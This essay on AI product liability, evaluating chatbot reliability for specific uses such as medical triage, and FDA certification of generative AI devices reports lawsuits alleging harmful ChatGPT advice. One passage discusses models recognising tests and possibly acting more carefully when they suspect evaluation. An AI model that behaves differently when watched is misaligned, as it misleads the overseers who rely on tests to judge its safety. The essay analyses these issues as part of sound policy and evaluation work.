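Scott Winters, a pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He says ChatGPT's reassurance about his dizziness led him to delay care before a pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that ChatGPT allegedly mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance. In a later suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Neither account is a court finding.

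OpenAI has less basis for blaming misuse in these cases than in *Raine*. Its current rule on licensed advice doesn't cover a man asking about his own dizziness. OpenAI would have to rely mainly on its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and is no substitute for a doctor. Winters's main difficulty may be the mushroom case, because OpenAI can describe a wrong answer as bad information. He would do better to argue that the product lacked an adequate way to recognise a possible emergency.

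A general warning about reliability helped OpenAI win a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI pointed to terms warning that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The judge let the case proceed at first but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken the output as fact.

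That reasoning is hard to apply to medical advice. A statement is defamatory only if readers would take it as fact, so the warning undermined a necessary part of Walters's claim. An injured patient can admit that the product carried a warning and still argue that OpenAI should have designed it better.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, raise the further issue of a third party's crime. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For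 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These arguments concern whether the suits can continue and do not establish what ChatGPT did.

A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The outcome may therefore depend on what the gunman typed. An attack is much harder to foresee from a question about how a gun works than from a conversation that reveals a plan to attack a campus.

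The medical suits are the closest to the labeling proposal. In Winters's case, test results showing how often the model missed emergencies would be central. A rule against using ChatGPT to plan violence, by contrast, isn't based on the model's unreliability, since a more accurate model could be more useful for that planning. The same is largely true of the rule on self-harm advice, although the family's case in *Raine* also concerns whether the safeguards worked.

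### The driver who ignored Tesla's instructions

*Benavides v. Tesla* was tried before a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driving-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

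Tesla told drivers to pay attention at all times, and its manual described the steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways. McGee was not on such a highway, but the car let him use the system there. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored drivers better, and that its marketing had made people trust the system too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control.

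On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

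McGee bore most of the blame because he disregarded the instructions, but Tesla was still liable for letting the system work where it wasn't meant to. OpenAI faces a similar argument in *Raine* because its model allegedly kept assisting with a use that its terms forbade.

The comparison is limited because a car is plainly a product, and the people McGee hit had never agreed to Tesla's terms. A car can also use a map to identify highways, whereas a chatbot has to work out from a conversation whether someone is writing a novel or in danger. A plaintiff suing an AI developer may therefore find it harder to prove that a safer design was available. One jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts.

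### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

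An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" and how the maker presents it, including its labeling and instructions.

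The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Their examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of groups such as children. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A 16-year-old's breach of an age rule would therefore be a poor reason for an EU court to ignore how teenagers actually use a chatbot. A company can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, although that person's own fault can reduce what the company pays.

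Under the Directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant makes a plausible case. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Before an injury, an employer or patient has no comparable power to get a developer's test results.

The difficulty in the mushroom case remains, because the recitals distinguish software from information and treat the content of an e-book as outside the rules. A developer could argue that a wrong medical answer is information too. But a chatbot's purpose is to give answers, so if a court excluded all of them, the decision to cover AI would have little effect. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide where the boundary lies.

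### If a restriction counted as a label claim

Suppose a developer forbids unreviewed advice about dizziness because its model missed 8% of the emergencies in its tests. Under the weak version of the labeling proposal, the developer would have to publish that figure. If the model later falsely reassured a patient, the patient would use the figure to prove that the developer knew of the danger. An unexplained restriction would show only that the developer had thought of the use.

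This gives developers another reason to leave restrictions unexplained, and a reason to test less. Product liability law limits the benefit of ignorance, because a maker must also warn about dangers it should have known about. Lawmakers could also keep the published figures out of injury trials. Federal courts already exclude evidence of safety measures that a company took after an injury if the plaintiff offers it to prove a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. California doesn't apply its version of this rule to strict liability claims, so the Raine family may be able to use as evidence the parental controls that OpenAI announced after being sued.

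A similar rule excluding published test results would go too far. The developer knew those results before the injury, and patients would lose some of their best evidence. It would be fairer to let the developer show the jury that it had also disclosed the danger.

Disclosing a model's error rate can also help the developer's defence. A patient learns much more from "This model missed 8% of emergencies in our tests" than from "Do not use for medical advice," so a court is more likely to accept the first as an adequate warning. The patient would have to see it, ideally when asking about dizziness. The developer could still be liable for the design if a simple change would have caught most of those emergencies.

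Under the strong version of the proposal, a developer might avoid state claims altogether, as companies sometimes can when their products have passed a demanding federal review. The Supreme Court recognised this protection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart. Its label said not to use it in patients with arteries like his, and his doctor had also inflated it beyond the stated pressure limit. Because the FDA had given the device premarket approval, the Court held that federal law barred the claims that its design and labeling were defective. The Court did not decide the case on misuse.

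The 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court held that premarket approval sets federal requirements for the particular device, and that a jury verdict under state law could impose conflicting ones. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker violated the federal requirements.

Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed similar claims over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared that device through the 510(k) process, which only compared it with an older one. The agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval. Most makers of AI medical devices also used the 510(k) process, so they would generally be in the same position as the pacemaker's maker.

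A developer that only disclosed evidence under the weak version could not use the protection from liability in *Riegel*, because no authority would have approved anything. Approval under the strong version might not be enough either. The protection in *Riegel* depended on a clause that Congress wrote for devices, and prescription drugs have no such clause. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning even though the FDA had approved the label.

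If Congress created a similar shield for AI, it should cover only the use and model version that the authority had examined. Approval for drafting discharge summaries shouldn't protect a developer whose chatbot tells someone with an embolism to go home. Rinkerman cites the White House's March 2026 recommendation that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws. If Congress also blocked injury suits but required no product review, developers would get the protection Medtronic had in *Riegel* without the 1,200 hours of scrutiny.

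## Whether AI evaluations can show reliability for a particular use

An authority that approved one use of one model version would need to know how often the model fails at that use, as would a developer that had to publish an error rate. The fourth premise of the labeling argument is that AI evaluations can supply this evidence. They can for some uses, but the number of test cases needed rises steeply as the tolerated failure rate falls, and most published scores come from tasks and settings unlike the buyer's.

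### What a testable claim contains

The claim "reliable for triage" is too vague to test. A hospital's triage assistant might give good answers to a nurse who types full notes but poor ones to a patient typing on a phone, and doctors could disagree about which answers were mistakes. A testable claim has to specify six things, which the table illustrates with invented details.

| Part of the claim | Example |
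|---|---|
| Task | Sort adult patients into four levels of urgency |
| Users | Triage nurses who have trained on the product |
| Conditions | Typed English notes with vital signs, in a hospital emergency department |
| Product version | The model, instructions, filters and connected software as of 1 December 2026 |
| Failure | The assistant puts a patient who needs immediate care in one of the two lowest levels |
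| Tolerated failure rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients who need immediate care |

Defining failure differently can reverse a result. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of competence, the trainees beat the strongest medically specialised model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. But in a subjective assessment, the best models scored higher than the experts for appropriateness of treatment and expressed empathy. A developer could truthfully advertise those scores without mentioning the objective results.

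Someone also has to choose the tolerated failure rate, which is a judgement about harm that testing can't settle. The nurses' error rate is a natural starting point. If they underrate 2 emergencies in 100, requiring software to underrate no more than 1 in 1,000 might keep out software that would save lives. The number of users matters too. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week asked one question, and 1 in 10,000 got a dangerous answer, that would be 30,000 people a week.

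### Working back from what the model can do

European device law requires a maker to state an intended use, estimate its risks, reduce them, and monitor the risks that remain. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that this order doesn't suit language models. Its hypothetical example is a tool that helps family doctors spot lung cancer on chest X-rays in patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it about suspected cancer, as the maker intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the tool answers, although the maker never assessed the risks of that use.

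The tool might also invent symptoms that aren't in the patient's notes. Its maker would struggle to estimate how likely this is to cause harm, because the invented symptoms could relate to any lung disease. Further training on human feedback can penalise obvious falsehoods, but raters would find it much harder to notice a plausible symptom that this patient doesn't have.

Onitiu and colleagues want makers to find out what a model can do before defining its intended use. A maker would try different questions and wordings, identify which errors remain after training, and then decide which questions the product is for and how doctors should ask them. They see this as an addition to the existing process. Makers that build on someone else's model would also need better documentation from its developer.

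The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but its advice on writing a claim is good. However, a maker that tries fifty kinds of question and keeps the five with the best scores will probably have kept some that did well by luck, so it needs to test the final claim on fresh cases. It also has to stop the product from answering the other forty-five kinds, as UpDoc did when it prevented its insulin software from interpreting symptoms, or the doctor with the abscess question will still get an answer.

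### How many trials it takes

Suppose the triage assistant makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

That means 299 trials without a failure for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the number needed for 1 in 100 rises from 299 to 473.

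The failure must be possible in each of these trials. The claim in the table concerns patients who need immediate care, so healthy people with sore throats don't count towards the 2,995. If one arrival in fifty needs immediate care, the hospital would have to follow about 150,000 arrivals, more than most emergency departments see in a year. It could instead collect old emergency cases from several hospitals, but then it would be testing under conditions other than its own.

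The formula also assumes that the results are independent of one another. Testers often break this assumption by running the same case several times. If they run 300 patients' notes ten times each, they get 3,000 results. But if the assistant is either right every time or wrong every time for a given patient, the repeat runs add no information, and the testers have learned about only 300 patients. A standard correction divides the number of results by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* measures how strongly the results for a case agree. With ten runs and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 545 independent ones.

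A model's repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, runs each model several times on a set of mostly software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a good average can therefore still fail every time on the task a particular customer needs done.

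Unrepresentative trials are a worse problem, because running more of them doesn't fix it. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes with notes from fluent English speakers but misjudges 5% of emergencies when the patient speaks through an interpreter. If those patients make up a tenth of emergencies, the overall failure rate is 1 in 200, five times what the claim allows. Testers who used only notes from fluent speakers could run 30,000 cases and see no failures.

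### Long tasks and high success rates

METR's time horizons illustrate the difference between capability and reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that METR predicts a model will complete at a given success rate. The headline figures use 50%. At that rate, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. This is very fast progress in capability, but a triage assistant that succeeded only half the time would be useless.

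Horizons shrink quickly at higher success rates. In March, in an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. METR gets both figures from one curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

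Here *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of well under a minute.

That last figure is too uncertain to take literally, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve is also sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures make the overall trend harder to estimate, but they may be the most important part of the data for a hospital.

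Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

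METR's tasks also differ from much ordinary work because they are self-contained and most have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

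Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. By Naam's calculation, the extrapolations imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the companies' data imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The size of that gap is doubtful. Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into time horizons, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the direction fits other evidence. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

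That test is closer to what a buyer needs, because an employer set the tasks and the standard. A hospital couldn't use it to judge reliability at triage, but a test for one use doesn't need to cover others. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to lengthen about as fast as those at 50%, so a use that is unreliable now may soon become reliable.

### Medical chatbots with and without people

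A randomised trial at the University of Oxford measured how much worse people did on medical scenarios with a model's help than the model did alone. Doctors wrote scenarios covering ten medical conditions. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were leading models in late 2024. They also assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to work through scenarios either with one of the models or by another method, usually a search engine.

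Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor, about 56% of the time. Volunteers who used the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. Volunteers who used other methods identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

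The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the drop. People didn't know what information the model needed, small differences in wording produced very different answers, and the models gave a mix of good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One described "the worst headache ever," which had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told that person to get help at once. The other described a "terrible headache," and the model advised resting in a dark room.

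The volunteers were acting out illnesses, and a person in real pain might give more detail, or less. The models are also long out of date. A newer one might ask when the headache started, which would fix part of the problem. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much, since the old models already recognised 95% of the conditions.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a more recent product, ChatGPT Health, within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variations, and compared the 960 responses with the judgement of three physicians. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. The product handled textbook emergencies correctly, according to Mount Sinai, where the researchers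 work. If the variations of a case tended to succeed or fail together, the test was closer to 60 independent trials than to 960, but even a small sample is enough to show that a 52% error rate in emergencies is too high.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute that the test measured triage at all. They object that its prompts forced the product to choose one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message, and forbade it to wait for answers to clarifying questions. They ran 17 scenarios of their own on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this exam format and as messages a patient might type.

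The answer format made a large difference for two models in one asthma case. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, both recommended it in all 25. The two Claude models each recommended it in all 25 runs with either format. Across all 17 scenarios, though, natural messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

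This is a strong objection to treating 52% as ChatGPT Health's failure rate in normal use. It is weaker as a defence of the models:

- They still chose the wrong level of urgency in about three of every ten natural messages, although some of those errors may have been overcautious.
- The forced letters can't be the whole explanation. On the original researchers' exact prompts, which also demanded a letter, GPT-5.2 recognised both emergencies in all 16 variations, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the asthma emergency in 7 and a diabetic emergency in 9.
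- Two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers.
- Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested underlying models rather than the product.

Even a perfect score of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and all 25 runs concerned the same patient. Each developer now has a better model, but a newer model's higher general scores wouldn't show how often it misses an emergency. Someone would have to repeat the test, preferably in both formats.

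Benchmarks outside medicine have similar weaknesses. In a 2025 review led by Bean, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it measures. Many of the benchmarks lacked a clear definition of the ability being measured, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. A score without a margin of error can't support a claim about a failure rate, even if the questions closely match the use.

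### Leaked questions, test awareness and the wrong configuration

A model may have seen the test questions during training. METR checks for this by comparing results with and without its public tasks, which it can do only because it keeps other tasks private. Removing the public tasks makes little difference to the 50% horizon for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR's analyst thought the scores looked legitimate, since the drop came mainly from a handful of optimisation tasks, where the model is especially strong. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof that questions leaked.

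Some models also show signs of recognising tests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that four lettered options and a ban on clarifying questions are an obvious clue. The problem seems to be growing, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs of this than in the previous model. How much this matters depends on the use. A model has no obvious reason to calculate insulin doses correctly only when it suspects a test, but it might well be more careful then about adding warnings, refusing requests or following rules. Tests of those behaviours could make it look safer than it is.

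Testers can also evaluate a different configuration from the one people use. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, with rates of one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the consumer product. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the web.

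Anthropic's reply was reasonable in principle, since filters, instructions and web access can all change an answer. The same reasoning applies to favorable results, so a developer that tests a model with web search can't use the score to show that a customer's chatbot without search is reliable. If the nonprofit is right about the web results, the difference in setup explains little of Claude's error rate.

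### Testing closer to real use

Each of these problems has a partial remedy. Private test cases deal with leaked questions, as long as their holders don't keep giving the developer detailed scores to train towards. A hospital already has a good private test in its own records, which cover patients with real, messy symptoms and include both what they told the triage nurse and what turned out to be wrong with them.

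A hospital could also run the assistant silently for several months, hiding its answers from the nurses and comparing them with the nurses' own afterwards. This would test the assistant in its real configuration on current, representative cases, with no extra risk to patients. Nothing about the requests would mark them as a test. But this would measure only the assistant's performance. The Oxford results suggest that the hospital should then study what nurses do with the assistant's advice, including whether they stop noticing its mistakes.

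Showing that an AI system is reliable for a particular use takes a trial with users. Adam Mahdi, who led the Oxford research group, compares such trials to the clinical trials that regulators require for new medicines. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, written for a centre at the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji agrees that performance in real triage is the test that matters.

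The usual objection to testing reliability for a particular use is that AI changes too fast. Bean and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time the developers had released newer ones. A developer could reduce the problem by using a large trial to learn how people misunderstand the product, then checking each new version with a smaller trial and a full set of private cases. These checks would not be enough for some large updates. If a new model asks patients different questions, the old trial provides little evidence of how they will answer.

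Monitoring after release can supply the large number of cases that trials can't. OpenAI could collect 2,995 conversations about dizziness very quickly, but it wouldn't learn which of those people had an embolism unless they told it or sued. People whom the chatbot wrongly reassured may be the least likely to report back. A hospital can follow its patients to learn what happened to them. A developer that releases its model's weights usually can't see the conversations, let alone the outcomes. Monitoring also detects failures only after people have been exposed to them, which is easier to accept for discharge summaries that a doctor checks than for advice to someone alone at home.

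### Why unreliability is easier to show

Showing that a product is unreliable often takes far fewer test cases than showing that it is reliable. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant misses fewer than 1 emergency in 100. Two misses in 20 representative trials are enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level, because an assistant that met the claim would miss two or more less than 2% of the time. Supporting the claim at that level takes at least 299 trials, even with no misses.

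Testers don't need a representative sample to show that a hazard exists. If a red team finds that a chatbot repeatedly responds to one description of a brain bleed by telling the person to lie down, the developer has the kind of known hazard that the drug rule requires for a contraindication, whatever the chatbot's overall error rate.

Evidence that a model is unreliable can still be wrong. GPT-5.2 appeared unreliable on asthma when it had to answer with a letter, but it did better when it could answer in its own words. A model may also fail because the tester gave it poor instructions or withheld a tool that customers would have. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly, especially when capabilities are doubling every few months. A developer that restricts a use because of test failures should therefore say which version and configuration it tested, and test again when it releases a new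 model.

This makes the weak version of the labeling proposal feasible. A developer that says its model misses too many emergencies can support the statement with a few dozen well-chosen cases. A developer may also have good reason to restrict a use in which it has measured no failures, such as fully autonomous weapons. The tolerable rate of attacks on the wrong people is presumably very low, and no one can draw a representative sample of future battles, so a developer could honestly believe that the model isn't reliable enough without being able to estimate its failure rate. Lawmakers should let the developer say that it has not shown the model to be reliable and explain what evidence is missing. Requiring proof of failure would push developers to drop cautious restrictions on the uses that are hardest to test.

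The strong version needs evidence of reliability, and the fourth premise holds for only some uses. The premise is most plausible when the task is narrow, there are many cases, someone can check the answers, and a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Doctors could check 299 discharge summaries in a few weeks. Nobody could do the same for everything people ask ChatGPT about their health, because there is no single task to sample and no agreed definition of failure. The worst mistakes may also be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.

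## Certifying AI for particular uses

A large hospital could check a few hundred discharge summaries itself, but a small clinic would probably want to rely on somebody else's tests. In use-specific certification, a body other than the seller finds that a product meets a stated standard for one defined use. The strong version of the labeling proposal would make certification compulsory, while the weak version would only require developers to disclose evidence. The argument's fifth premise, that such duties would do more good than harm, depends on who does the testing and on what developers do to avoid it.

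The most detailed official proposal is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026. According to the agency's page for it, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. It also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. The paper covers only products that are medical devices, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT Health is one.

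The FDA has little experience with generative AI. A spokesperson for its parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none that used generative AI. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement about its insulin software.

### Two scales of risk

The FDA is considering rating each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart risk score, without pointing to any action. At higher levels, it directs the user to do something, then acts under a professional's supervision, and finally acts alone. The second scale is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The table arranges some examples from the FDA's discussion paper, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device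 Discussion Paper* (2026).

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises the user** | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice about chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower the rating, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA would also consider how a conversation might shift from giving information towards giving instructions.

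This is more precise than usage policies, which sort uses by field. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the same review for treating a mild rash as for treating a stroke. But as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, the two scales don't show how much evidence each rating requires or how the ratings relate to Classes I, II and III.

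The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but worries that abrupt jumps in FDA requirements could lead manufacturers to design products to avoid the stricter requirements instead of reducing risk. For example, a developer could train its chatbot to replace "Go to hospital now" with "Some people with these symptoms go to hospital." The FDA addresses this by judging the substance of the advice, but the Chamber is right that reviewers need worked examples to do this consistently.

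The Chamber also objects to rating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts information for a future appointment with a recommendation to change medication immediately. The FDA is concerned that patients may not recognise a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A doctor at the appointment could catch the mistake, so the FDA could reasonably rate the first function as less risky without assuming that patients are good at checking answers.

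### Examining software like a doctor

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that under the paper's approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product rather than the foundation model alone, because the product's instructions, guardrails, document searches and interface can all affect its performance.

The evaluation would have two stages, loosely based on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, which would draw on ten elements in four groups:

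- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when the wording changes, and good performance for different groups of patients.
- **Agents only:** safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

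A chatbot fails if it refuses too many questions or tells every user to go to hospital, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot decline every difficult question. The company would have to set its test methods and pass marks in advance. Innolitics reports that the graders, whether human experts or another language model, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

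The second stage is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches in increasing order of rigour: old patient records, silent use alongside normal care, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study, but old records shouldn't be enough for a chatbot that patients use alone. In the Oxford trial, much of the trouble came from what people left out when they described their symptoms, and records written by a nurse wouldn't reveal those omissions.

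The FDA also has to decide how well a product must perform. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparisons: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice." The panel is the more demanding standard if several experts catch mistakes that one would miss. About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a product could match the median clinician and still be worse than the doctor a particular patient would have seen.

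The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a product with the care people would get without it, which might be a long wait for a specialist or nothing at all. This comparison is the most relevant to patients, but its result varies by location. The same triage assistant could worsen care in a teaching hospital and greatly improve it in a rural clinic without a doctor. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price wants evaluators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, largely because AI could widen access where expertise is scarce. A certificate could account for the variation by naming the setting it covers.

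The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks that show where a product works and where it doesn't. This is a good reason not to take the comparison with doctors too far. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer the hard questions can almost always handle the easy ones. In METR's results, strong models occasionally failed very easy tasks, so a good exam score is weaker evidence for a model than for a doctor about tasks the exam didn't cover.

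In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on an FDA law blog, Lenz (2026) sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for testing that device makers already do. Lenz thinks the paper doesn't explain how a maker should first write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, nobody can set a sensible pass mark.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

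The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours postmarket monitoring. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. It says monitoring would continue as the product changed and catch failures that nobody predicted.

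But patients would bear the extra uncertainty. Suppose the FDA let the triage assistant onto the market after 299 trials without a missed emergency, instead of 2,995. The FDA could be confident only that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100. If hospitals used the assistant for 10,000 emergencies before the first review, it could wrongly tell almost 100 people to wait. That risk might be acceptable if nurses checked the assistant's answers or if they made more mistakes without it. The risk would be much harder to justify for someone at home with only a chatbot.

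The arrangement also works only if the regulator acts on bad results. The FDA was slow to do so with Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. It approved the drug in 2011 on the condition that the maker run another trial. In 2019 that trial failed to confirm a benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. If the initial evidence for a product is weak, its certificate should expire unless the maker produces good monitoring results, so that the maker doesn't benefit from delay.

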